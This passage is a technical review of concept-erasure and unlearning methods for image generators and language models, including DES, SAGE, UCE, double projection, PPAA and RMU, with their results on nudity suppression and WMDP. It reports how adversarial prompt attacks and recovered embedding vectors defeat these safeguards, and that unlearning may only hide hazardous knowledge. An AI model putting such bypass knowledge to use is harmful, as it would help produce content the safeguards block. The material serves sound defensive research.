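| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.71 | 0.50 | 63.1 |

The two measures can come apart. Suppose that every harmless vector turns by an angle $\theta$ towards one shared direction that starts at right angles to all of them. A pair with cosine similarity $c$ then has a new similarity $c'$ such that

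$$1 - c' = \cos^2\theta\,(1 - c)$$

A shared turn by an angle $\theta$ shrinks the spread by the factor $\cos^2\theta$ but keeps the similarities in the same order, so every prompt keeps its neighbours. A turn of 27 degrees would give DES's spread ratio of 0.80. The safe loss in DES could cause some of this, since it pushes all harmless vectors away from nudity and may leave them with a shared component in the opposite direction. But a shared turn would leave the Jaccard similarity at 1, and under DES it is only 0.52, so the prompts must also have moved relative to one another.

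The preservation term in DES does little to stop that, because it compares each prompt only with its own original position. If "two dogs" and "three dogs" start 10 degrees apart and each moves 5 degrees towards the other, they become identical, and the denoising network can no longer draw the right number of dogs. The ordinary cosine loss for this shift is only 0.004 per prompt.

### What eleven categories can support

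Within DES, the categories that contracted most also lost most on TIFA. Food contracted most, with a spread ratio of 0.68. A category's TIFA loss has a correlation of −0.86 with its spread ratio and −0.90 with its Jaccard similarity.

If the eleven categories were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about −0.54 to −0.96 for the spread ratio and from −0.65 to −0.97 for the Jaccard similarity. Some association is therefore very likely, but the data can't show which measure predicts the damage better. The categories are also not independent, because one prompt can have questions about food, colour and counting.

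Food also has a large influence, accounting for 55% of the variation in TIFA loss between categories, but it cannot explain the whole correlation. If the other ten categories showed no association, food alone could produce a correlation no stronger than −0.78.

Contraction may also accompany the damage without causing it. Food prompts may overlap more with whatever the safety methods change, so that training both moves their embeddings further and spoils their images more. The results for MACE suggest something like this. MACE changes the denoising network and leaves the text encoder alone, so its spread ratio and Jaccard similarity should both be exactly 1. Yet it lost 13.7 points on TIFA overall and 29.2 on food, its worst category. Food was also the worst category for Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP. Changes to the text embeddings cannot explain MACE's losses, and whatever made food its worst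 category may also contribute to the losses under DES.

The comparison between methods is also mixed. AdvUnlearn has almost the same Jaccard similarity as DES but scores 8.5 points lower on TIFA. The spread ratio separates the two better, but only a few methods change the text encoder, and those methods differ in many other ways.

### SAGE: preserving spread and local similarities

An intervention gives better evidence about cause than a correlation does. SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) keeps the DES losses and adds two preservation terms for harmless prompts. The first penalises contraction:

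$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_0 - S_\theta)$$

This loss is one-sided, so it is zero whenever the spread is at least as large as in the original encoder. It constrains only the spread, not the position of each prompt, so the spread would stay the same if "cat" and "three dogs" swapped positions.

The second term preserves the pattern of similarities. For each prompt in a batch, SAGE finds the 15 most similar prompts according to the original encoder. It then compares the similarities of these pairs before and after training, standardising both sets to mean 0 and variance 1:

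$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \tilde S_\theta(i,j)\, S_0(i,j)$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs, and $S_0(i,j)$ and $\tilde S_\theta(i,j)$ are their standardised similarities in the original and retrained encoders. The average product of two standardised quantities is their correlation, so this loss is zero when the old and new similarities correlate perfectly. It does not penalise a uniform contraction like the shared turn described above, which the spread loss covers.

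Each prompt's neighbours are the 15 most similar prompts in its batch of 128, or about 12% of the batch. In a random batch, most of them will not be closely related to the prompt.

The tilde means that SAGE adds the original vector for "nudity" to every retrained embedding before measuring the new similarities. Yousaf and colleagues worried that restoring the original pattern exactly would also restore its links to nudity. With the shift, the loss is zero if every harmless embedding equals its original minus the nudity vector. The encoder can thus preserve relations between prompts while moving all of them away from nudity. The safe loss in DES uses the same technique.

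### How this differs from matching distributions

Like MMD, the spread loss describes a whole set of vectors, but it is much cruder, since very different distributions can have the same spread. Neither would change if "cat" and "three dogs" swapped positions, but the structure loss usually would, since both prompts would have the wrong neighbours.

Preserving similarities alone is not enough either. Ignoring the nudity shift, if all the embeddings rotated together, every cosine between them would stay the same. The structure and spread losses would both be zero, but the denoising network would receive vectors it was not trained to use. MMD would normally detect this, and so would the original preservation term, which SAGE keeps.

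The Carnegie Mellon students used MMD to make unsafe embeddings resemble safe ones, while SAGE compares harmless embeddings with their originals. Yousaf and colleagues did not test an MMD term between the original and new harmless embeddings, which would be the natural alternative to the spread loss.

### What the ablation supports

Yousaf and colleagues added the two terms to DES separately and together.

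| Added to DES | ASR | TIFA | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| Spread loss | 1.1% | 74.5 | 26.2 | 15.74 |
| Structure loss | 1.7% | 76.0 | 26.2 | 15.99 |
| Both | 1.2% | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 |

Either term alone recovers most of the drop in TIFA score. The combination is a compromise, with a higher ASR than the spread loss alone and a lower TIFA score than the structure loss alone. It comes first only on CLIP score, which Yousaf and colleagues consider too coarse. The 0.6-point TIFA gap between the structure loss and the combination is small enough that it could be chance.

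The differences in ASR are even less certain, as another of their experiments shows. They varied the number of neighbours $K$ and measured ASR on up to 250 prompts from each attack set.

| K | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 3.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 2.3% |

The ASR probably differs between these settings because it varies by a few percentage points from one training run to the next. There is no reason to expect 15 and 50 neighbours to be safer than 20 and 25. On Ring-A-Bell, which has 107 prompts, the ASR ranged from 2.8% to 15.9%. The differences of up to 0.7 points in the main ablation are well within this variation. Yousaf and colleagues also chose $K = 15$ because it did best on these attacks, so the ASR of 1.2% for the full method is probably somewhat too low.

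The same variation weakens the evidence for the nudity shift. The ASR was 4.3% without the shift and 1.1% with it, yet the version with the shift reached 4.1% at $K = 75$. The shift has a plausible rationale, but repeated training runs would be needed to confirm that it helps.

Another test compared the one-sided spread loss with a symmetric version, $(S_\theta - S_0)^2$, which also penalises expansion. The symmetric version did worse, with an ASR of 2.4% against 1.1% and a CLIP score of 25.9 against 26.4. Yousaf and colleagues conclude that the encoder needs freedom to expand. But the finished SAGE encoder has a spread ratio of 0.96, so it contracted slightly and there would have been little expansion to penalise. Squaring also weakens the penalty for small gaps, which could by itself explain the lower CLIP score. A gap of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the one-sided loss but only 0.01 to the symmetric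 one.

The fidelity results are more stable. CLIP score stayed between 26.3 and 26.5 for every value of $K$, well above the 25.5 of plain DES. The available figures suggest that SAGE does more than increase the total weight on preservation, as raising $\lambda$ does in DES. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAGE has a CLIP score of 26.29 and an ASR of 0.87% over four attacks. In the sweep by Ahn and Jung, DES reached a similar CLIP score only between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, where its ASR rose from 2.55% to 9.70%. A direct test would measure TIFA along the same sweep.

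SAGE's advantage over DES may be smaller in other settings. When Yousaf and colleagues trained both methods on violent and illegal content as well, SAGE had a CLIP score of 24.9 and their copy of DES had 24.7. Ahn and Jung themselves reported 24.90 for DES trained on this broader content. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE lowered TIFA from 79.1 to 75.7 and still had an ASR of 12.2%. The re-test doesn't include DES on that model, so it doesn't show whether the added terms helped there.

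SAGE did well under U3-Attack, in which an attacker with access to the text encoder optimises the prompts. Its attack success rate was 1.3% to 2.3%, depending on the classifier, compared with 2.6% to 6.8% for AdvUnlearn. DES was not included in this test either, so it is unclear whether preserving more of the original structure makes an optimised attack easier.

### Two very different scores for Safe-CLIP

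Safe-CLIP, which moves each unsafe prompt only as far as its harmless partner, ranks last on TIFA in the re-test. Published results for Safe-CLIP vary too much to conclude from this ranking that such nearby targets are a disadvantage.

| Tested by | Stable Diffusion | FID, undefended | FID, Safe-CLIP | CLIP score, undefended | CLIP score, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Jung | 1.5 | 16.57 | 17.49 | 26.46 | 25.73 |
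| Yousaf and colleagues | 1.4 | 17.23 | 33.40 | 26.5 | 22.3 |

Safe-CLIP barely changes the model in the first test, but in the second its FID is almost double that of the undefended model. In the ShieldCLIP paper, by the group that created Safe-CLIP, Safe-CLIP raised the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by only one point, which agrees with the first test.

The version of Stable Diffusion is unlikely to be the cause, because the other models score similarly in both tests. AdvUnlearn's FID, for instance, is 18.94 in one and 20.67 in the other. A smaller sample of images can inflate FID. When Ahn and Jung computed it on a quarter of their prompts, even the undefended model scored between 32 and 37. But a smaller sample would not systematically lower CLIP score, TIFA or GenEval, and Safe-CLIP did poorly on all three in the re-test.

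A more likely cause is that the two groups tested different versions of Safe-CLIP. Yousaf and colleagues write that they generally used published models, but for Safe-CLIP followed the set-up in an earlier paper from their group. That paper, *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025), retrained Safe-CLIP with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 48 for nine passes through the data. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128. The retrained version produced harmful images for 16.1% of I2P prompts, compared with 22.2% for the original, so the two evidently behave differently.

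Retraining would also explain why Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP have nearly identical TIFA scores in the re-test (60.1 and 60.7), whereas their FIDs were far apart in the ShieldCLIP tests (15.7 and 25.4). But if retraining had simply made Safe-CLIP suppress more, it should also have blocked more attacks. Instead, its average ASR on the four attack sets that both groups used was slightly higher in the re-test (41.5% against 37.3%).

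The re-test's figures for Safe-CLIP conflict. Its table for Stable Diffusion 1.5 lists a CLIP score of 25.73, the same as Ahn and Jung report, but its tables for version 1.4 list 22.3. No other method's score differs nearly as much between the two versions. Testing the published Safe-CLIP encoder and the retrained one on the same TIFA test would show how much of the apparent damage comes from the method and how much from the retraining.

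## Suppressing concepts in the attention layers of image generators

DES and SAGE change the embeddings that the text encoder outputs. Another group of methods leaves the encoder unchanged and alters how the denoising network uses those embeddings. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt influences the picture only through the cross-attention layers, and each layer takes in the embeddings through two matrices. A developer can calculate new matrices in seconds or train them, which takes longer.

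### How a prompt enters the picture

A cross-attention layer works with queries, keys and values, as *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) explains. The layer computes a query $q$ from the activation at each location in the unfinished image. From the embedding $c_j$ of each prompt token, it computes a key and a value:

$$k_j = W_k c_j, \qquad v_j = W_v c_j$$

It then compares the query with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

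$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The key determines where a token affects the image, and the value determines what the token contributes there.

Replacing the key and value matrices can give the embedding of "nudity" the key and value that the old matrices produced for another phrase. The encoder still outputs the same vector for "nudity", but the denoising network responds as if the prompt had contained the other phrase. Some information about nudity can still reach the network because the encoder mixes information between tokens. In "naked man", for example, the embedding of "man" also contains some of the meaning of "naked".

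Changing keys is riskier than changing values. *ConceptSplit* (2025) compared the two when teaching image generators new concepts. Changing the keys made the attention weights noisy, while changing only the values kept them focused. Most erasure methods discussed here change both.

### Closed-form editing as a least-squares problem

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced UCE, which calculates the new matrices without any training. Let $W_0$ be an original key or value matrix and $W$ its replacement. Each concept $c_i$ in the set $E$ to erase has an anchor $c_i^*$, the concept that should take its place, and $P$ is the set of concepts to protect. UCE minimises

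$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2$$

The first sum is a pull term and the second a preservation term. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$W\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^\top\Bigr) = \sum_{i\in E} W_0c_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P} W_0c_jc_j^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracketed matrix, $N$, gives the solution. The inverse exists only if the embeddings in $E$ and $P$ span the whole space, so Gandikota and colleagues add every basis direction to the protected set.

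With one target $c$, the edit shifts the output for any other embedding $p$ by

$$(c^\top N^{-1}p)\;W_0(c^*-c)$$

The target also moves in this direction. Suppose $W_0$ is the identity, the target is (0.8, 0.6), the protected concept is (1, 0), and the two basis directions each have a weight of 1. The target moves 40% of the distance to its anchor, and the protected concept shifts by 24% of the full distance between the target and its anchor. If both embeddings were ten times as long, the target would move 97% of that distance and the protected concept 2%, because the basis directions would have less relative weight.

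To suppress nudity, Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt as the anchor. This barely changed ordinary images, which had a CLIP score of 31.26 against 31.32 for the original model. But it reduced nudity on the I2P prompts by only 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u, a method that fine-tunes the denoising network. UCE can also erase only a limited number of concepts before image quality suffers. After it erased 100 artists' styles, the CLIP score was 30.08, but after 500 it was 21.06 and the FID had risen from 14.49 to 72.40.

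### What the two projections do

At the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, replaced UCE's compromise between erasing and protecting with a strict rule. Their first projection constructs the anchor. The user names some safe concepts, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix $S$, and the anchor is the closest point to the target that a combination of them can reach:

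$$c^* = S(S^\top S)^+S^\top c$$

The superscript $+$ denotes a generalised inverse. This step keeps what the target shares with the safe concepts and removes the rest. For example, if the safe concepts are "tower" and "factory", the anchor for "church" might keep the tall walls but lose the stained glass.

The second projection protects the other concepts by allowing only updates $\Delta W$ that have no effect on their embeddings. Let $c_\perp$ be the part of the target at right angles to all the protected embeddings. The smallest update that still sends the target to its anchor is

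$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,c_\perp^\top}{\|c_\perp\|^2}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the target now reaches its anchor and the protected concept does not move. UCE would approach the same solution if the weight on its basis directions shrank towards zero.

As a result, concepts outside the protected set can shift more than the target does. In the example, $c_\perp$ is (0, 0.6), so an unprotected concept at (0, 1) shifts 1.7 times as far as the target. If the target lay closer to the protected concept and $c_\perp$ had a length of only 0.1, the unprotected concept would shift ten times as far as the target. If $c_\perp$ were zero, no permitted update could erase the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest protecting a small set of related concepts, or only the main directions of a larger set.

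*SPEED* (2025) traces the strict rule to continual learning, where it keeps a model from forgetting earlier tasks. Fang and colleagues later used it in AlphaEdit (2024), a method for editing the knowledge stored in language models. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) uses a softer version that changes only values and reduces, but does not rule out, the effect on directions important to the retained concepts.

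### Results of double projection

Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and five painters' styles, one at a time. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased concept, and how many percentage points accuracy fell on the other concepts.

| Test | Erased concept, UCE | Erased concept, double projection | Loss on others, UCE | Loss on others, double projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
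| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Styles, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Objects, FLUX | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Both methods take about seven seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the trained method of Bui and colleagues takes 91 minutes. In the object test, the trained method left 9.6% of the erased objects recognisable and lowered the score for the other objects by 5.6 points.

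Much of the apparent difference in erasure between UCE and double projection comes from how UCE handles phrases. UCE edits only the last token, so it turns "golf ball" into something like "golf sphere", which still produces golf balls. Golf balls and cassette players account for most of UCE's 7.8%. Over the other eight objects, the two methods erase nearly the same amount, with the erased concept still recognisable in 1.3% of images with UCE and 0.8% with double projection. Double projection has a clearer advantage in preservation, with a loss of 1.9 points on the same eight objects, compared with 5.0 for UCE.

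Protected concepts still lost some accuracy under the strict rule, which should leave them completely unchanged. Zhang and colleagues explain that a word's embedding depends on its position and on the words around it, so protecting "church" does not fully protect "an old church by a river". In FLUX, they edited the encoders' embedding layers instead of the attention layers, before position or context could affect the vectors, and the losses were smaller.

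None of these experiments involves nudity, violence or adversarial prompts. Even if a classifier no longer finds churches in the images, someone trying to recover them might still succeed. Nudity should also be harder to erase than a church because so many words can evoke it.

### What the ablations of double projection test

The main results do not test the first projection, because Zhang and colleagues used a single safe concept as the anchor for each target, to match UCE. With only one safe concept, their method uses that concept's embedding directly.

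The only ablation of the first projection concerns churches in FLUX. With "factory" as the only anchor, the classifier still recognised a church in 12% of images. Adding "tower" reduced this to 3% and cut the loss on other concepts from 0.3 to 0.1 points. A wider choice of safe concepts may well help, but "tower" could also be a good anchor for "church". A run with "tower" alone would help distinguish these explanations.

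*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang et al., 2026) treats its comparison with UCE as an ablation of the second projection, since both methods use the same anchors. The last-token problem confounds this comparison. The appendix includes one fairer comparison, in which UCE edits every token of the phrase. The erased concept then remained recognisable in 2.0% of images, but recognition of the other concepts still fell by 16.2 points, compared with 3.3 under double projection. (The text assigns these figures to golf balls, but they match the cassette player's in the main results.) This is good evidence that the second projection protects other concepts, though it comes from erasing only one object.

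### Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring

UCE and double projection send the harmful concept to a fixed point. In October 2026, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, introduced PPAA, which trains the same key and value matrices but only requires the concept to end up within a certain region. Let $p_e$ be the embedding of the concept to erase and $p_g$ that of a more general anchor. For nudity, these are "naked person" and "dressed person". The two main losses are

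$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \cos(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_{\text{push}}\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} = \max\Bigl(0,\; m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\cos(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)}\Bigr)$$

The push term moves the concept's key and value away from their original positions until the cosine similarity falls to $m_{\text{push}}$. The pull term takes effect only if the concept loses too much of its original similarity to the anchor, which means more than 60% with the default $m_{\text{pull}} = 0.4$. The pull therefore limits how far the concept drifts from the anchor rather than moving it all the way there. If the original similarity to the anchor is 0.5 and $m_{\text{push}}$ is 0.2, for example, the final vector can have a similarity of just 0.2 to both its old position and the anchor.

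The pull uses a ratio rather than a fixed threshold because initial similarities to the anchor vary widely, from 0.126 to 0.881 across 50 celebrities. A fixed threshold of 0.4 would require some vectors to move much closer to the anchor while allowing others to lose more than half their similarity.

The loss also has two preservation terms. One keeps the anchor's keys and values pointing in their original directions, and the other keeps the model's first noise prediction for an empty prompt close to the original. Training takes 1,000 steps.

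### Removing the push or the pull

Chatthee and colleagues did not report a run without either term, but the formulas show that the model would not change at all without the push. The pull and both preservation terms are already zero before training, so the original weights minimise the remaining terms.

Like the origin term in the student project, the push has zero gradient at the start of training, and no other loss is active yet. In exact arithmetic, training would never begin. Rounding errors presumably start it, which would make the initial direction largely accidental.

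Without the pull, the push would still stop at its margin, but nothing would keep the concept near its anchor. Chatthee and colleagues expect this to damage related concepts. For example, erasing Barack Obama might also suppress features he shares with other people and so degrade pictures of Will Smith. When choosing settings, they tried $m_{\text{pull}} = 0$, which leaves the pull inactive unless the vector turns more than 90 degrees from the anchor. They chose 0.4 for its balance of erasure and preservation on a separate set of celebrities, which is indirect evidence that the pull helps.

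In the published ablations, lowering $m_{\text{push}}$ from 0.8 to 0.2 gradually removed the target concept from the images. Replacing the ratio with a fixed threshold, replacing cosine similarity with squared distance, and dropping both preservation terms each worsened the balance between erasing a concept and preserving its neighbours.

### How PPAA compares under attack

The table shows results for models trained or edited to suppress nudity. CMMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between CLIP embeddings of images from the original and changed models, multiplied by 1,000. Lower values mean the changed model's images stay closer to the original's. DUO trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images, and STEREO searches for adversarial prompts during training.

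| Method | ASR before attack | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, CCE | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26% | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 41% | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| PPAA | 8% | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |
| DUO | 2% | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |

PPAA preserves ordinary images best and does better than UCE on every measure, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to UCE because Chatthee and colleagues gave it only the anchor to protect, without its usual list of other concepts. PPAA's ASR of 83% means it offers little protection against a determined attacker with access to the model. DUO resists both attacks much better and preserves images only slightly less well than UCE, so it looks like the better choice for suppressing nudity. The case for PPAA is stronger for celebrities, artistic styles and trademarked characters, where damage to closely related concepts matters more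 and where PPAA gave the best balance in the tests.

### Why prompt-based guidance fails on suppressed concepts

A developer might combine concept suppression with a method that steers each image away from harm during generation. In November 2025, Shin, Na and colleagues found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that such combinations often help little or even make the model less safe.

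Image generators normally strengthen the effect of a prompt by comparing two noise predictions, $\epsilon_c$ with the prompt and $\epsilon_0$ without it. SLD adds a third prediction, $\epsilon_n$, for a list of unwanted words such as "nudity", and subtracts its effect:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + s(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0) - \mu(\epsilon_n - \epsilon_0)$$

The weights $s$ and $\mu$ set the strength of each part. If the model has been trained to ignore the word "nudity", $\epsilon_n$ is almost the same as $\epsilon_0$, so the last term subtracts almost nothing. UCE should cause the same problem, since it gives "nudity" the keys and values of the empty prompt. SAFREE instead moves the prompt's embeddings away from those of the unwanted words, but in a suppressed model, the embeddings that still produce nudity may lie elsewhere.

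Shin and colleagues replace the words with a vector recovered from the suppressed model using a set of harmful images. This vector still represents the concept in the model, although the ordinary words no longer do. They tested both the words and the vector on four versions of DUO with 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts. The parameter $\beta$ controls how close each version stays to the original model, and a lower value allows stronger suppression.

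| β | DUO alone | SLD, words | SLD, recovered vector | SAFREE, words | SAFREE, recovered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 15.8% | 3.2% |
| 1000 | 28.4% | 28.4% | 1.1% | 31.6% | 4.2% |
| 2000 | 55.8% | 51.6% | 6.3% | 43.2% | 5.3% |

The recovered vector gave a lower ASR in every case, often by a wide margin. The failure of the words is harder to attribute to DUO's training, because SLD did little even for the undefended model in the tests by Yousaf and colleagues. SLD may be weak against such attacks.

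The results for violence, which used 150 ordinary I2P prompts, support the explanation better. On the least suppressed model, SLD with words lowered the ASR from 81.3% to 42.0%. On the most suppressed model, the ASR rose from 39.3% to 44.0%, which could be due to chance. The words stopped helping as suppression became stronger, as expected if they were losing their meaning.

Using the recovered vector also changed the images more. In the nudity test at $\beta = 1000$, similarity to the original model's images fell from 0.77 with DUO alone to 0.63 with SLD and 0.59 with SAFREE. DUO alone can sometimes do about as well if its suppression is stronger. At $\beta = 500$ it had an ASR of 7.4% and a similarity of 0.70, close to the 6.3% and 0.71 of SLD with the recovered vector at $\beta = 2000$. The vector's advantage is in reaching lower ASRs, since DUO alone never got below 7.4%. The advantage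 is larger for violence, where SAFREE with the recovered vector reached an ASR of 5.3% at a similarity of 0.68, while DUO's best ASR was 24.7%, at 0.63.

Shin and colleagues tested only DUO. Each model normally needs its own vector, but one recovered at $\beta = 500$ also worked on the other three versions of DUO, with an ASR of at most 9.5%. The same vector produced a harmful image when they used it as a prompt for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a developer who relies on this defence would have to keep the vector secret.

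## Sending harmful activations towards a random vector: RMU

Much of the work on suppressing concepts by changing a language model's activations builds on Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards a long vector in a random direction, while its activations on ordinary text stay the same. The later layers cannot use the altered activations, so the model's answers to questions about the hazardous subject become little better than guesses.

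On Zephyr-7B, a common test model, RMU lowers WMDP scores to near chance and MMLU scores by less than two points. However, a harmless question that contains a hazardous term can trigger the same disruption, and the method may hide knowledge rather than erase it. High-level representation misdirection, a method presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, brings the idea back to image generators.

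### From a novice's activations to a random vector

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the WMDP questions and CUT, an unlearning method that pushed activations in a meaningful direction. For a keyword such as "bioterrorism", they gave the original model one prompt that called it a novice at the subject and another that called it an expert. They subtracted the expert activation from the novice one and trained the model to add this difference to its activations on hazardous text, so that it would know only as much as a novice.

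The ICML version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, from later that year, instead presents RMU, which uses a random vector in place of the novice direction. According to *Beyond Forgetting*, Li and colleagues argued that the forgetting may come from making the activations longer rather than from any specific direction.

The two methods have similar results. The table combines Li and colleagues' tests of CUT with a later test of RMU from *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

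| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.7 → 28.8 | 44.8 → 28.0 | 58.5 → 56.9 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The larger model lost more general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling by almost four points. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities.

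### The two squared-error terms

Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activation of the model in training at one chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ the activation of the frozen original at the same layer. RMU draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 before training and chooses a length $c$. For hazardous texts $x_f$ and benign texts $x_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

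The first term is a pull term, and the second is a preservation term with weight $\alpha$.

For example, suppose the activation on a hazardous text is (3, 4), the random direction is (0.8, −0.6) and $c = 20$, so the target is (16, −12). The pull term starts at 13² + 16² = 425 and falls to about 106 when the activation is halfway to the target, at (9.5, −4). If the same training moves a benign activation from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9), the squared error is only 0.02, but it adds 24 to the loss with the weight of 1,200 that Chen and colleagues used.

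How far the harmful activation can move depends on how much the benign ones move with it. Suppose that benign activations shift by a fraction $\rho$ of whatever distance $m$ the harmful activation moves, and that the target is a distance $D$ away. The loss is then $(D-m)^2 + \alpha\rho^2m^2$, which is lowest at

$$m = \frac{D}{1+\alpha\rho^2}$$

With $\alpha = 1{,}200$, the harmful activation covers 89% of the distance if $\rho$ is 1%, 48% if $\rho$ is 3%, and 8% if $\rho$ is 10%. Real training is more complicated and stops before reaching the minimum, but the formula shows why the choice of benign text matters so much.

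Li and colleagues took their hazardous text from biology papers and from code and documents on GitHub. They also collected benign text from the same fields, but CUT worked better when the benign text was unlike the hazardous text, so they used Wikipedia articles from Wikitext instead. They calculated the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to train the 34-billion-parameter model.

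### How a random vector disrupts later layers

Each layer of a model like Zephyr rescales its input to a standard length before processing it. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 and training adds a component of length 90 at right angles to it. The total length is about 90.6, so after rescaling, the original content has about 11% of its former strength. The large component also stays in the activation until the end of the model, where it outweighs the later layers' adjustments.

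The added component is also very unlikely to represent a meaningful concept in the model. *Beyond Forgetting* proves that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any given concept. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound gives a probability of at least 98.8% that their cosine similarity lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

Li and colleagues saw the effect in Yi-34B's output after applying CUT. They ran an automated attack on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The original model gave the correct answers within 50 steps, while the model treated with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500. The difference was large, but two prompts are too few to establish a success rate.

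It is less clear whether the knowledge is gone. The Center for AI Safety claimed on its page *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Li and colleagues supported this by training linear classifiers to read the right answers from the activations at every layer. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. But *Beyond Forgetting* concedes that the related methods it tests may only mask knowledge. Its main method adds the same vector to every harmful activation, which would leave the differences between those activations intact.

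A linear classifier can correct for a shift that is the same for every input, so the classifiers' failure suggests that CUT did more than shift the activations. But the information could still be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. RMU pulls harmful activations towards a single point, so it would remove all the differences between them if the pull term reached zero, but the preservation term normally prevents this.

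### Choosing the length

In the formula above, the fraction of the distance that the harmful activation moves does not depend on $D$, so a longer target vector moves harmful and benign activations further by the same factor. If the vector is too short, the original content stays strong enough for later layers to use, but if it is too long, the model performs worse on benign text.

Chen and colleagues tested the extreme case, a target of zero, with their own variant of RMU. The average WMDP score fell only from 54.8% to 53.9%, probably in part because the activations start relatively close to zero, so the pull toward zero is weak compared with the heavily weighted preservation term. Shrinking an activation also does little by itself, because the next layer rescales it.

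Activations usually grow longer in later layers, so a length that overwhelms the original content at layer 7 may be too short at layer 20. Adaptive RMU therefore scales the vector with the original activation:

$$c(x_f) = \beta\,\|h_0(x_f)\|$$

With $\beta = 3$, an activation of length 10 gets a target of length 30, and one of length 60 gets a target of length 180. A fixed target length of 30 would be three times the length of the first activation but half the length of the second.

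In Chen and colleagues' test on Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered the average WMDP score to 26.0%, compared with 28.4% for RMU, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 55.0% against 56.9%. A stronger setting could explain both differences. A fairer comparison would vary the length of the target vector in both methods and check whether one lowers the WMDP score more at the same MMLU score.

### Why the vector has to stay fixed

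RMU draws its random vector once. *Beyond Forgetting* tested drawing a new one at every training step, using a related method called Representational Addition (RAd). Like CUT, RAd adds a vector to the original activation, so its target is $h_0(x_f) + c\,u$.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | Cosine similarity to the original activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | – |
| RAd, fixed vector | 26.5 | 56.4 | 0.11 |
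| RAd, new vector at each step | 53.1 | 58.2 | 0.98 |

With new vectors, the model forgot almost nothing. *Beyond Forgetting* attributes this to updates that point in unrelated directions and undo one another. The squared error makes the result exact. If $v$ is drawn at random with mean $\bar v$, the expected pull term is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\|h - (h_0 + c\,v)\|^2 = \|h - (h_0 + c\,\bar v)\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

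Training with changing vectors therefore has the same expected gradient as training with their average. Random directions average to zero, which leaves $\|h - h_0\|^2$. The pull term then preserves the activations on hazardous text, so it is unsurprising that they kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 to their original positions.

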